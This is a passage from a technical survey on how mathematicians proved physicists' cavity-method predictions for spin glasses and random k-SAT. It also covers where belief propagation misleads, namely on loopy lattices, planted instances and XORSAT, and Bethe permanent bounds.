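Below T = 1 the overlap varies, and no single q makes the discarded term vanish. Guerra therefore replaced q with a function q(x), as in Parisi's solution, and showed in 2003 that every such function gives an upper bound on ln Z. Parisi's formula is the lowest of these bounds. Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that this bound is tight by showing that the discarded terms vanish for the best function as N grows. His proof applies interpolation to pairs of configurations with a prescribed overlap and shows that pairs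 with the wrong overlap carry negligible weight. Dmitry Panchenko later proved that the overlaps have the tree structure Parisi described, at least after a small change to the model that does not affect ln Z per spin in the limit.

### The upper bound for k-SAT

Sparse systems are harder in one respect. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) point out in *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k* that a spin in the SK model has so many neighbours that their individual effects average out. But a variable in a 3-SAT formula near the threshold appears in only about a dozen clauses, so the details of each one matter.

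Interpolation still works. Silvio Franz and Michele Leone, followed by Panchenko and Talagrand, adapted it to k-SAT with a finite penalty β for each violated clause. Their easy system replaces every clause with k separate factors, each acting on one variable. A factor pushes its variable the way a clause would if the other k − 1 variables were independent, with probabilities drawn from a trial distribution of messages. Changing the factors back into clauses alters ln Z by an amount that the Bethe formula predicts, minus a sum of terms proportional to

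x^k − kxy^(k−1) + (k − 1)y^k.

There is one such term for each positive integer r, where x is the fraction of literals that are false in all of r configurations drawn from the system, and y is the average of the rth power of the trial message. For k = 3 the expression equals (x − y)²(x + 2y), which is nonnegative because x and y are. The Bethe formula is therefore an upper bound on the average of ln Z per variable for any trial distribution. A clustered version gives a 1RSB upper bound.

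Ding and colleagues use the clustered version to prove that formulas above the predicted threshold have no solutions. A solution violates no clauses and contributes 1 to Z, so a formula with a solution has ln Z ≥ 0 for every β. They insert the SP fixed point as the trial distribution and show that, above the threshold, the bound tends to minus infinity as β grows, so the average of ln Z per variable is negative at some finite β. Since ln Z per variable hardly differs between large formulas, almost all of them have a negative ln Z and therefore no solution.

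### Why counting pairs of solutions fails

Proving that solutions exist below the threshold is much harder. For long clauses, known algorithms stop finding solutions far too early, so the proofs have to show that solutions exist without producing any. They rely on an inequality for the number of solutions Z:

probability that Z > 0 ≥ (E[Z])² / E[Z²].

In the earlier example, one formula in 1,000 has a million solutions and the rest have none. E[Z] is 1,000 and E[Z²] is 10^9, so the bound E[Z]²/E[Z²] is 0.001, which equals the fraction of formulas that have a solution.

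The ratio does not have to be close to 1, because Friedgut's theorem shows that the change from solvable to unsolvable is sharp. If at least 1% of formulas have solutions at some density as n grows, then almost all formulas have them at any slightly lower density.

E[Z²] is the expected number of pairs of solutions. Take two assignments that agree on a fraction z of the variables. Each violates a random clause with probability 1/2^k, and both violate it with probability z^k/2^k, because they must agree on all k of its variables. The expected number of such pairs of solutions grows like e^(nφ(z)), with

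φ(z) = ln 2 − z ln z − (1 − z) ln(1 − z) + α ln(1 − 2/2^k + z^k/2^k).

At z = 1/2 this matches (E[Z])². In 3-SAT, for example, the last logarithm becomes ln(49/64), which is twice ln(7/8). The method works only if φ has its maximum at z = 1/2. But the number of pairs peaks at z = 1/2, where its slope is zero, while the probability that a pair satisfies a clause rises with z, so the maximum of φ always lies above 1/2. In 3-SAT at density 3 it is at z ≈ 0.645, and for 1,000 variables E[Z²] exceeds (E[Z])² by a factor of more than 10^11. The inequality then gives a lower bound of less than 10^−11 on the probability that a solution exists, although almost all large formulas at that density have one.

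The cause is the "populism" that Achlioptas and Peres described, not clustering. *Going after the k-SAT Threshold* (Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou, 2012) explains why it occurs at every density the paper studies. A formula's majority weight is the fraction of its literal occurrences that are true when every variable takes the sign in which it appears more often. A formula whose majority weight is higher than usual by ξ has probability of about e^(−cξ²n), but its expected number of solutions is larger by a factor of about e^(c′ξn), where c and c′ are positive constants. For small ξ, c′ξ is larger than cξ², so unusual formulas always dominate the average. Fixing in advance how often each variable appears with each sign does not prevent this, because other quantities still fluctuate, such as the number of clauses that the majority assignment violates.

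Clusters of solutions create a separate obstacle near the threshold. Suppose every formula has a million clusters of 1,000 solutions, and one formula in 1,000 also has a giant cluster of 10^15 solutions. The average number of solutions is about 10^12 and the average of its square is about 10^27, so the second-moment inequality shows only that a solution exists with probability at least 0.001, although every formula has one. If we count clusters instead, the average is about 10^6, the average of the square is about 10^12, and the lower bound is almost 1.

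### From solutions to clusters

Successive proofs came closer to the predicted threshold by counting different things. The table leaves out terms that vanish as k grows.

| Year | What the proof counts | Density reached | Value at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | solutions whose exact opposite is also a solution | 2^(k−1) ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2 | 363,407.9 |
| 2003 | solutions in which half of all literal occurrences are true | 2^k ln 2 − (k ln 2)/2 − 1 − (ln 2)/2 | 726,809.2 |
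| 2012 | solutions that lean towards the majority as BP predicts | 2^k ln 2 − (3 ln 2)/2 | 726,816.5 |
| 2013 | clusters | 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2 | 726,816.7 |

Dimitris Achlioptas and Cristopher Moore obtained the first of these bounds, and Achlioptas and Peres the second. Both proofs avoid the majority problem by counting only solutions that cannot lean towards the majority, but as density rises, these run out well before the others do. Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou counted solutions that do lean, and used BP's probabilities to set by how much. Their 2012 bound stops at the density where physicists predict condensation, the point above which a few clusters hold most of the solutions.

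Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou (2013) passed that point in *The Asymptotic k-SAT Threshold* by counting clusters. They describe each cluster by a cover, which marks every variable as true, false or free, the same three values that SP uses. In a cover, every clause contains a true literal or at least two free ones, and every true literal is forced by some clause whose other literals are all false.

We find a solution's cover by marking as free every variable that no clause forces, and repeating until nothing changes. In the earlier three-clause loop ("x1 or x2", "not x2 or x3", "not x3 or x1"), suppose we start from the solution with all three variables true. No clause forces x2, so it becomes free. Then nothing forces x3, and after that nothing forces x1. All three end up free, although x1 is true in every solution. Ding and colleagues give a padded version of this loop as an example of what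 the description misses, since x1 is frozen only through the loop. They say that in most situations the description agrees with the variables' actual freedom.

The 2013 bound is within about 2^(−k/2) of the known upper bound. The proof uses only each variable's immediate surroundings, which corresponds to one round of SP.

### The exact threshold for long clauses

Ding and colleagues removed the remaining error by proving that, for every k above some constant k₀, random k-SAT has a fixed satisfiability threshold equal to the 1RSB prediction. They first showed that the prediction is well defined. They started the SP equation for the distribution of messages from the value 1/2 and proved that it converges for densities between 2^k ln 2 − 2 and 2^k ln 2, and that the complexity Σ falls steadily with density and crosses zero once. Interpolation then gives the upper bound on the threshold.

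For the lower bound they count clusters, but they fix far more of the formula's structure than earlier proofs did. How strongly a variable leans towards true or false depends on its own clauses, its neighbours' clauses, and so on outwards, so they fix the share of variables that have each possible neighbourhood up to a distance R. Each R gives a lower bound on the threshold, and they prove that these bounds tend to the predicted value as R grows.

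Some neighbourhoods are hard to handle, for instance when a variable appears in far more clauses than usual. Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou could remove variables with unusual numbers of clauses because their result allowed a small error. Proving the exact threshold requires the fraction removed to shrink to zero as R grows, so some irregular variables must stay. Ding and colleagues remove variables so that a wide buffer of ordinary ones surrounds each remaining irregular one.

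The proof then has to show that, of all the ways two clusters of the same formula could be correlated, the uncorrelated case contributes most to the expected number of pairs. This is a maximization over a very large set of probabilities, and it may have many local maxima. The proof improves the probabilities on one tree-shaped piece of the formula at a time and holds the rest fixed. On a tree the problem is convex, so it has no misleading local maxima, and its solution follows message-passing equations. Extra weights at the edge of the tree keep the boundary probabilities fixed, like the Lagrange multipliers in the derivation of BP from the Bethe free energy. The effect of the boundary shrinks towards the middle of the tree, which is why the buffers of ordinary variables are needed. This keeps E[Z²]/(E[Z])² bounded, where Z is the number of suitable clusters, and Friedgut's theorem completes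 the argument.

The proof takes several ideas from physics: the counting of clusters, their description by frozen and free variables, the formula for the threshold, and the trial distribution for interpolation. It does not rely on the physicists' assumptions, such as the independence of distant variables inside a cluster. The theorem would stand even if the rest of the predicted phase diagram were wrong.

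Ding and colleagues did not calculate k₀, and they could not extend their analysis of the SP equation to all k ≥ 3. For clause lengths between 3 and k₀, nobody has proved even that a single threshold exists.

### What is proved about 3-SAT

The best proven lower bound for the 3-SAT threshold is 3.52 (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2025, *The Random k-SAT Gibbs Uniqueness Threshold Revisited*), about 82% of the predicted value. It comes from analyzing a simple algorithm that sets variables one at a time and whose progress on a typical formula follows a system of differential equations. For clauses of four or more literals, the best lower bounds come from proofs that show a solution exists without finding one.

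Refinements of the average-count argument lowered the upper bound on the 3-SAT threshold from 5.19 to about 4.49, which ruled out the RS estimate of 4.60. Interpolation gives a better bound. Chatterjee and colleagues state that for short clauses, too, it can verify an upper bound equal to the 1RSB prediction, which is 4.267 for 3-SAT. The interpolation bound holds for any trial distribution, so it does not depend on a proof that the SP equation has a proper solution at k = 3, but the figure of 4.267 still comes from evaluating the bound numerically.

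Interpolation rules out a threshold above 4.267, so if that prediction is wrong, it is too high. Lundow and Markström's measurements, which gave some evidence for a threshold of at most 4.262, are consistent with this bound. A proof of the matching lower bound would settle the question, but between 3.52 and 4.267 there is only experimental evidence, such as the SP-guided solver's success at 4.24.

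### Counting solutions

The threshold proofs do not give the total number of solutions because they count only clusters or specially selected solutions, which are exponentially fewer. Achlioptas and colleagues proved the first complete result on the number of solutions for random k-SAT. Their theorem covers 2-SAT and confirms the RS formula up to the threshold. Counting solutions exactly is intractable for 2-SAT formulas in general, even though finding one is easy.

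Their upper bound comes from interpolation, and their lower bound comes from a rigorous version of the cavity argument, which compares a random formula with n variables to one with n + 1. Both are built from a formula that has n variables and slightly too few clauses, α(n − k + 1) on average. Adding α(k − 1) random clauses gives an ordinary formula with n variables. Adding a new variable with kα clauses instead gives an ordinary formula with n + 1 variables. If the existing variables are nearly independent, the first change adds α(k − 1)·E[ln C] to ln Z and the second adds E[ln V]. The second minus the first is the RS formula for the entropy density, and summing it over all sizes up to n gives ln Z.

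The argument needs a proof of near-independence. Achlioptas and colleagues proved Gibbs uniqueness, which means that fixing distant variables has no effect on a chosen variable in the limit, even when those distant variables are set to the most damaging values found in any solution. The earlier test with a large disturbance is less strict because it takes the distant values from a random solution.

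The distant values can be chosen in an astronomical number of ways, but on a tree a single choice pushes the chosen variable furthest towards true. You find it by setting that variable to true and working outwards. If a variable's value already satisfies the next clause, you give the clause's other variables values that don't satisfy it. Otherwise, you give them values that do. Achlioptas and colleagues had to show only that the influence of this one choice fades with distance.

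Chatterjee and colleagues extended the result to every k ≥ 3, proving that the RS formula gives the number of solutions for densities up to the Gibbs uniqueness threshold, where this strong independence ends. Andrea Montanari and Devavrat Shah had earlier proved a similar formula for assignments that violate at most a vanishing share of the clauses, but nobody could show that these are about as numerous as true solutions.

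A new difficulty for k ≥ 3 is that one added clause could, in rare cases, destroy every solution and change ln Z by an amount proportional to n. Chatterjee and colleagues control this with an algorithm that sets a few chosen literals to true and then repairs the formula by setting further literals. If the algorithm sets L literals in total, at least Z/2^L solutions agree with the chosen ones. They prove that L is usually small.

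The exact Gibbs uniqueness threshold is unknown for every k ≥ 3. The table converts the results to clauses per variable. The second column gives the density below which the formula has no giant connected component and the RS formula therefore holds trivially.

| Clause length k | RS formula trivially correct up to | Proved up to | Gibbs uniqueness ends by | Satisfiability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
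| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.448 | 1.637 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.311 | 1.545 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.253 | 1.404 | 21.117 |

The proof covers about a tenth of the solvable range for 3-SAT and about 1% for 5-SAT, and this is the part where the RS formula was least in doubt. For a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables at density 0.448, the RS estimate is only about 20% below the crude estimate that treats clauses as independent. At density 3, it is lower by a factor of about a million. Even if the Gibbs uniqueness threshold were known exactly, this proof would not extend beyond density 1.637 for 3-SAT, whereas physicists expect the RS formula to hold up to 3.86.

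### When belief propagation is right

Gibbs uniqueness is much stronger than the condition physicists thought necessary, which was only that two randomly chosen variables are nearly independent. Coja-Oghlan and Perkins (2018), in *Belief propagation on replica symmetric random factor graph models*, proved that this weaker condition is enough for a broad class of random systems, including k-SAT with a finite penalty β. When this condition holds, the true messages, which are the exact probabilities after deleting a constraint, satisfy the BP equations with a small total error. If the Bethe estimate per variable also converges, it converges to the correct value of ln Z per variable.

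The theorem does not guarantee that running BP finds the true messages. A system can have other fixed points, as in the four-variable example where the starting messages determined the answer. The theorem also assumes strictly positive factors, though Coja-Oghlan and Perkins say their argument extends easily to at least one model with hard constraints.

They also proved that a system passes the test on pairs if it passes the test with a large disturbance. The converse is false. In random graph colouring, for example, correlation with distant sets of variables appears well before pairs become dependent. This agrees with the predicted gap between clustering and condensation in 4-SAT.

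Coja-Oghlan, Müller and Ravelomanana (2020) studied k-SAT with long clauses and a penalty β of at least 1 in *Belief Propagation on the Random k-SAT Model*. They showed that if random pairs of variables are nearly independent, BP started from uniform messages gives the right value of ln Z per variable at densities up to 2^k ln 2 − 10k. But when they wrote, near-independence had been proved only up to densities of about (ln k)/k, which is less than one clause per variable, while the satisfiability threshold is close to 2^k ln 2.

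They proved only one result without any such condition, that BP fails just below the satisfiability threshold. For large k and a large penalty β, random pairs of variables are correlated at all densities from about 2^k ln 2 − (3 ln 2)/2 up to the threshold. In that window, which is about 0.19 wide, BP's estimate of ln Z is wrong by an amount proportional to n, however many rounds it runs. The proof is by contradiction. If pairs were independent, ln Z would equal the RS value, but interpolation with clusters gives an upper bound below that value. The result confirms the density at which physicists had predicted that the RS assumption breaks down.

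### A selected record

Wherever mathematicians have completed the proofs described here, the result agrees with the refined cavity prediction. This is strong evidence in one respect, because matching upper and lower bounds rule out a formula that is only approximately right, and a proof is valid even if its ideas came from physics. The agreement for k-SAT with long clauses is also far from trivial, because the prediction requires solving an equation for a whole distribution of messages.

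But the proofs cover cases where independence is more plausible to begin with. They need long clauses, low densities or a problem with a convenient symmetry, such as requiring each clause to contain both a true and a false literal. Long clauses give each variable so many occurrences that most neighbourhoods look alike, and at low density influence dies out quickly. 3-SAT near its threshold has neither advantage, so the theorems provide little direct evidence about whether 4.267 is exact.

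The record also reflects the timing of the proofs, because mathematicians set out to prove the physicists' final formulas after experiments and stability tests had eliminated earlier ones. Guerra and Talagrand worked on Parisi's solution rather than the RS solution at low temperature, and Ding and colleagues worked on a threshold formula that physicists had already revised. Someone with a new cavity estimate for a different system is in the same position as the physicists who made the first attempts. For the 3-SAT threshold, those attempts gave 4.60, 4.48, 4.396 and 4.256, which differ from the current prediction by about 8%, 5%, 3% and 0.3%, respectively.

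## Loops, planted solutions and other instances where the method misleads

The confirmed predictions concern typical instances of sparse random systems. An instance from another source may contain many short loops, a deliberately planted solution, or constraints that obey an algebraic rule. BP runs on such an instance as it does on a random one, but it often returns a wrong estimate without any sign of trouble.

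### A magnet on a square grid

The standard example of short loops is the Ising magnet on a square lattice. Each spin interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The energy is minus the sum of σ_iσ_j over neighbouring pairs, so neighbouring spins tend to be equal. At high temperature, about half of the spins point each way. Below a critical temperature, most point the same way. Lars Onsager solved this model exactly in the 1940s, and the critical temperature is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269.

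The naive mean-field equation for this magnet, m = tanh(4βm), has a non-zero solution once β exceeds 1/4, which gives a critical temperature of 4. BP is more accurate because a spin passes on to each neighbour only what it receives from the other three. Each interaction multiplies a small bias in a message by tanh β, so biases grow when 3 tanh β is greater than 1. This gives a critical temperature of 2/ln 2, or about 2.885, which is still 27% too high.

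The rest of the error comes from the squares. Two neighbours of a spin usually have another neighbour in common, so they remain correlated after we remove the spin, but BP treats them as independent. Its messages depend only on how many neighbours each spin has, so it gives the same answer for every graph with four neighbours per spin. For a large random graph of that kind, 2.885 is correct. Such a graph contains about ten squares on average, however large it is, while a lattice of 100 by 100 spins contains 9,801.

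BP's output gives no sign of this error. At temperature 2.5, BP converges from slightly leaning messages to a fixed point at which every spin points up with probability 0.87, and a mirror-image fixed point has every spin pointing down with the same probability. In the earlier example with four variables, two such fixed points described two real halves of the distribution, but the lattice has no such halves at this temperature. Slow convergence doesn't reveal the error either. Mooij found, on a random graph of 50 spins, that the number of rounds BP needs peaks where the fixed point with no lean becomes unstable. On the lattice that happens near 2.885, and nothing special happens to BP at 2.269.

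BP estimates Z much better than it describes the spins. At the exact critical temperature, the Bethe estimate of ln Z per spin is 0.925 and the true value is 0.930, yet BP gives each spin a probability of 0.93 of pointing in the same direction. Someone who checked only ln Z would wrongly conclude that BP described this magnet well.

Conflicting interactions make the error easier to see. On a triangular lattice each spin has six neighbours, and if every pair prefers to differ, no triangle can satisfy all three of its pairs. Yet at the BP fixed point where no spin favours either value, every pair differs with certainty as the temperature falls to zero. Each pair then has entropy ln 2, and there are three pairs per spin. The Bethe formula subtracts five single-spin entropies of ln 2, giving −2 ln 2, about −1.39 per spin. The exact value is 0.323. Pelizzola, in *Cluster Variation Method in Statistical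 Physics and Probabilistic Graphical Models*, traces the failure to probability tables that agree with one another but can't all come from one joint distribution. Three spins can all have pairwise correlation c only if c is at least −1/3, but in BP c can approach −1.

### Larger regions

The oldest way to correct for loops is to treat small groups of variables exactly. The clauses "x1 or x2 or x3" and "x2 or x3 or x4" share two variables, which makes the shortest possible loop in a factor graph. They have 13 solutions, but BP estimates 12.68 because it sends separate messages about x2 and x3, as if they were independent. A single message about the pair, with a probability for each of its four joint settings, removes the loop. The count is then exact. If x2 and x3 are both false, x1 and x4 must be true, which gives one solution. Each of the other three settings leaves x1 and x4 free, which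 gives twelve more.

Generalized belief propagation does this on a large system. We choose overlapping groups of variables, called regions, and pass messages about the joint settings of the variables that regions share. The entropy formula adds the entropies of the regions and corrects for overlaps. On the square lattice with squares as regions, it is

(sum over squares) − (sum over neighbouring pairs) + (sum over spins).

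Each spin lies in four squares and four pairs, so the formula counts it once (4 − 4 + 1 = 1). Domínguez, Mulet and colleagues (2016) found in *Gauge-free cluster variational method by maximal messages and moment matching* that the critical temperature in this approximation is 2/ln((5 + √17)/4), or about 2.426. The table gives their results for lattices of two to five dimensions, converted to temperatures.

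| Dimensions | Naive mean field | Bethe | Squares as regions | Best known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.885 | 2.426 | 2.269 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.933 | 4.610 | 4.512 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.952 | 6.755 | 6.682 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.963 | 8.821 | 8.781 |

The Bethe error falls from 27% in two dimensions to 2% in five. In higher dimensions each spin has more neighbours, and any single square matters less.

Larger regions improve the estimate further. Pelizzola used zigzag strips of increasing length on the square lattice and extrapolated from six sizes to a critical temperature of about 2.274, within 0.3% of the exact value. But larger regions also need more computation, because a region of L spins has 2^L joint settings. A block of 18 spins, which Pelizzola believed to be the largest region anyone had used, has 262,144.

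Region-based methods handle loops inside a region correctly but neglect those that run through several regions. On an irregular network, it is also unclear which regions to choose. *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman, 2020) quotes an earlier description of the choice as "more of an art than a science".

Regions can also reduce an error without correcting the conclusion. If each spin on the square lattice also has its own random field, the spins have no long-range order at any temperature, however weak the fields. *Random Field Ising Model in two dimensions* (Domínguez, Lage-Castellanos and Mulet, 2015) found that both the Bethe estimate and the estimate from square regions predict such order at low temperature and weak fields, the latter over a smaller range.

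### Adding the loops back

BP's estimate is also the first term of an exact formula. Chertkov and Chernyak, in *Loop series for discrete statistical models on graphs*, proved that

Z = Z_BP · (1 + sum of r(C) over all generalized loops C),

where Z_BP is the Bethe estimate at a BP fixed point. A generalized loop is any part of the factor graph without loose ends, so it may branch, but every node in it has at least two neighbours in it. Each r(C) is a product of terms computed from BP's own probabilities.

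For a single loop of two-valued variables, r is the product of BP's estimates of the correlations between successive variables. In the three-clause loop where BP gave 3.303 instead of 3, these estimates are −0.403, 0.566 and 0.403. Their product is −0.0917, and 3.303 × (1 − 0.0917) = 3. The sum is finite on any finite graph, which Chertkov and Chernyak stress as its advantage over earlier corrections. *Loop series expansion with propagation diagrams* (2008) derives an equivalent form for models with pairwise interactions.

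The loop series is hard to sum because it has so many terms. Chertkov and Chernyak's example, with four variables and four factors, has 14 generalized loops, and a 10 by 10 lattice of spins has more than 10^24. Keeping only the shortest loops does not help on a lattice. At the fixed point where spins favor neither direction, each square contributes (tanh β)⁴, which is about 0.029 at the exact critical temperature. On a 100 by 100 lattice the squares alone add up to about 290, so they are not a small correction to 1. On a random graph with ten squares they would add about 0.3.

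*Message passing on networks with loops* (2019) accordingly describes perturbative corrections like this as suitable for networks with only a few short loops. A related correction by Andrea Montanari and Tommaso Rizzo, which starts from correlations between a removed spin's neighbours, works well in high dimensions. Domínguez and colleagues (2016) report that it gives critical temperatures of 8.745 in five dimensions and 4.193 in three. The three-dimensional value is 7% too low, hardly better than the uncorrected Bethe value, which is 9% too high. In two dimensions the correction diverges.

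### Messages from whole neighbourhoods

Kirkley and colleagues let the network determine the groups. For a chosen number r, the neighbourhood of a node contains its neighbours, the edges to them, and every path of length r or less that joins two of those neighbours. A node receives messages from every other node in its neighbourhood, not only from those next to it. Each message is a probability calculated after deleting all the edges in the receiving node's neighbourhood. The procedure then has two steps:

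1. Sum over all settings of a neighbourhood, weighting each by its interactions and by the incoming messages, to get a new outgoing message.
2. Repeat until the messages settle, then do the same sum once more for each node's own probabilities.

With r = 0 this is ordinary BP. Setting r = 1 accounts for triangles, and r = 2 for squares as well. The method is exact if no loop reaches outside the neighbourhoods. On the square lattice with r = 2, a neighbourhood is a block of nine spins with 512 settings, but longer loops remain, so the result is approximate.

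Kirkley and colleagues tested the method on magnets. Their first network had 9,447 nodes, with short loops of at most four edges and some long ones. Ordinary BP gave results far from those of simulation. Most of the improvement came with r = 1, and the calculation with r = 2 was about 100 times faster than the simulation. Their second network was a real power grid with 494 nodes. Ordinary BP misplaced the transition badly there, and the estimates came close to the simulation only at r = 3 and 4.

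The number of terms in the sum over settings doubles with every extra spin in a neighbourhood, so one very well-connected node can make the sum impossible to compute. In that case, Kirkley and colleagues estimate it by sampling inside each neighbourhood. This takes much less computation than sampling the whole system, because k samples from each of two neighbourhoods give k² combinations. *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, describes a variant that is faster on almost every network and equally accurate, provided that the loops stay within a stated bound.

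### Planted solutions

One way to generate test formulas for a SAT solver that are sure to have a solution is to choose an assignment first and then draw only clauses that it satisfies. A formula with such a planted solution is satisfiable at any density. For 1,000 variables at density 6, a random formula has about 10^−47 solutions on average, and the refined cavity method also predicts that it has none, but a planted formula of the same size and density has at least one.

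The calculation is correct for the distribution it assumes, but the planted formula comes from a different distribution. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the way the formula was made is an argument that was not given to the estimator.

A planted 3-SAT formula can be distinguished from a random one by counting how often each variable appears plain and negated, because a literal in a planted formula agrees with the chosen assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. At density 6, the squared difference between the two counts averages about 24.6, compared with 18 in a random formula. In a formula of 10,000 variables, this average varies by only about 0.3 by chance. The same bias helps to find the solution, since giving each variable the sign in which it appears more often gets about 73% of the variables right at density 6 and about 99% at density 100. Uriel Feige, Elchanan Mossel and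 Dan Vilenchik proved in 2006 that a simple message-passing algorithm leads to a solution of almost every planted 3-SAT formula above some large constant density.

Using the planted distribution in the equation for the messages, with true and false literals in a 4 to 3 ratio, corrects the typical-instance calculation. This requires knowing or noticing that the instance has a planted solution.

### Quiet planting

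Some planted instances have no such bias. Planting draws each instance with probability proportional to its number of solutions, which in random 3-SAT favours unusual formulas. But if almost every instance has close to the average number of solutions, planting hardly changes the probabilities, and no test can distinguish a planted instance from a random one.

In 2009 Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová coined the term "quiet planting" for planting that leaves no evidence. Their main example was graph colouring, in which joined nodes must have different colours. To plant a solution with five colours, we divide the nodes evenly among the colours and draw random edges only between nodes of different colours. A node's number of edges then gives no information about its colour. Krzakala and Zdeborová argued that the planting stays quiet up to the condensation transition, which for five colours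 is at an average of about 13.23 neighbours per node. In 2018 Coja-Oghlan, Krzakala, Perkins and Zdeborová proved the predicted formula for this transition for three or more colours.

Quiet planting is also useful. The earlier test with a large disturbance needs a random solution of a random instance, which is hard to find. With quiet planting, researchers choose the solution first and then draw an instance that it solves. Below the condensation threshold, the pair behaves like a random instance with a random solution, so they can start simulations from a typical solution without searching for one.

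Beyond condensation, BP can fail to detect the planted solution. Random graphs stop being colourable with five colours at an average of about 13.67 neighbours per node, but a planted graph always has the colouring used to build it. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 7,500 edges has an average of 15 neighbours per node. Messages that give every colour probability 1/5 are a fixed point of BP on any graph, and here they give an estimate of 5^1000 · (4/5)^7500, or about 10^−28, colourings. The estimate is the same for a random graph, where it correctly suggests that no colouring exists, and for a planted graph, where one does.

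The stability test does not help. In colouring with five colours, each step multiplies the mean squared size of a small disturbance by the average number of neighbours divided by 16. At 15 neighbours the factor is 0.94, so BP returns to the uniform messages after any small disturbance. If BP starts from the planted colouring instead, it stays close to that colouring, because about 84% of the nodes have neighbours fixed at all four other colours. So a second, correct fixed point exists, but BP reaches it only from a starting point that already contains most of the answer. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds the planted colouring when the average is between 13.23 and 16 neighbours. Above 16, small disturbances grow and BP can find the planted colouring without such a starting point.

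In 3-SAT a designer can hide a solution by choosing how many true literals each clause contains. If the average is 1.5 out of three, true and false literals are equally common, so a majority vote gives no information about the solution. Correlations between pairs of literals in a clause can still provide evidence of it. The only mixture that removes both the imbalance and the correlations has one true literal in three quarters of the clauses and three in the rest. Every clause then has an odd number of true literals, which makes the solution easy to find by another method.

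### Hidden algebra

A constraint on whether an odd or even number of variables are true can be written as a linear equation. If true is 1, false is 0 and 1 + 1 = 0, then "an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are true" becomes x1 + x2 + x3 = 1. In random 3-XORSAT, each of m equations contains three randomly chosen variables and has a random right-hand side.

Each equation rules out half of all assignments, so the average number of solutions is 2^(n−m), and the threshold cannot be above 1 equation per variable. The cavity method with clusters puts it at 0.918. For this problem the calculation has a simple form:

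1. If a variable appears in only one equation, that variable can always be set to satisfy the equation, so remove both.
2. Repeat until every remaining variable appears in at least two equations. These form the core.
3. Compare the number of variables in the core with the number of equations.

Below 0.818 equations per variable almost nothing remains. Above that density there is a large core, whose solutions differ from one another in a sizeable fraction of the variables, so each is the centre of a cluster. With 1,000 variables and 850 equations, the core has about 511 variables and 468 equations, which gives 2^43, or about 10^13, clusters of about 2^107 solutions each. At 0.918 the core has as many equations as variables, and beyond that it has more, so its equations almost surely contradict one another. With 950 equations for 1,000 variables, the average number of solutions is 2^50, yet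 almost every instance has none. Olivier Dubois and Jacques Mandler proved the 0.918 threshold in 2002.

The cavity method gives the right threshold and the right clusters for random XORSAT, but it is wrong to infer that clustered instances are hard to solve. Programs that change a few variables at a time tend to get stuck above the clustering density. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, still solves the whole system. For example, adding x1 + x2 + x3 = 1 to x1 + x2 + x4 = 0 modulo 2 eliminates x1 and x2, leaving x3 + x4 = 1. For 1,000 variables, elimination takes at most about a billion elementary steps, which a computer does in seconds.

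Gaussian elimination succeeds because it combines equations from anywhere in the system, while BP and local search use only neighbouring constraints. In XORSAT, BP's messages stay uniform, so it estimates that every variable is true with probability 1/2. This is correct for any variable that takes both values among the solutions, but it doesn't help in choosing a value.

The advantage disappears if the equations contain errors. If 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong, a combination of 100 equations is right with probability (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or about 57%, little better than chance. Cryptographers rely on the apparent difficulty of solving such noisy systems.

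Algebraic structure can also make the estimate of whether a solution exists wrong. A parity equation on three variables is equivalent to four 3-SAT clauses, each ruling out one of its four forbidden settings. Translating 950 equations on 1,000 variables gives a 3-SAT formula of density 3.8. Random formulas at that density have a vast number of solutions, but this one almost surely has none. The structure is easy to detect here because the clauses come in groups of four on the same three variables. In a random formula of this size, even one pair of clauses on the same three variables is unlikely.

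### Bounds that hold for every instance

For a few problems, the Bethe estimate has a guarantee that holds regardless of how the instance arose. The best known concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column, of the product of the chosen entries. If each entry is 1 when a given person can do a given job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to assign n people to n jobs, one each. Computing the permanent exactly is believed to be intractable.

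The Bethe permanent is the Bethe estimate for this counting problem. For a matrix with non-negative entries a_ij, its logarithm is the maximum of

sum over i and j of [p_ij ln(a_ij/p_ij) + (1 − p_ij) ln(1 − p_ij)],

where the numbers p_ij are non-negative and each row and column of them adds up to 1. Pascal Vontobel showed that this maximization has no misleading local maxima and that BP converges to the answer. Leonid Gurvits proved that the Bethe permanent never exceeds the true permanent. Nima Anari and Alireza Rezaei proved in 2018 that the true permanent is at most (√2)^n times the Bethe permanent.

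Neither bound can be improved in general. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones has permanent 2 and Bethe permanent 1, a factor of (√2)². Its factor graph is a single loop, and BP gives a count of one solution when there are two. If n/2 such blocks are placed along the diagonal of an n × n matrix, the errors multiply to the full factor of (√2)^n.

The error is usually much smaller than the guarantee allows. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the guarantee allows an error of a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, but if all the entries are 1, the actual error is a factor of about 15.

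A second guarantee covers systems whose factors favour agreement. Kuck and colleagues use the result that for two-valued variables with log-supermodular factors, the Bethe estimate at any fixed point is at most Z. A factor f on two variables is log-supermodular if

f(true, true) · f(false, false) ≥ f(true, false) · f(false, true).

The square-lattice magnet satisfies this condition, and so does the earlier example of four variables whose interactions favor equal values, where every BP estimate was too low. When the interactions favored unequal values instead, the condition failed and BP's estimate was too high. The guarantee does not limit how far below Z the estimate may be. It also does not extend in general to estimates built from larger regions, which Pelizzola notes are usually more accurate but need not bound the true value.

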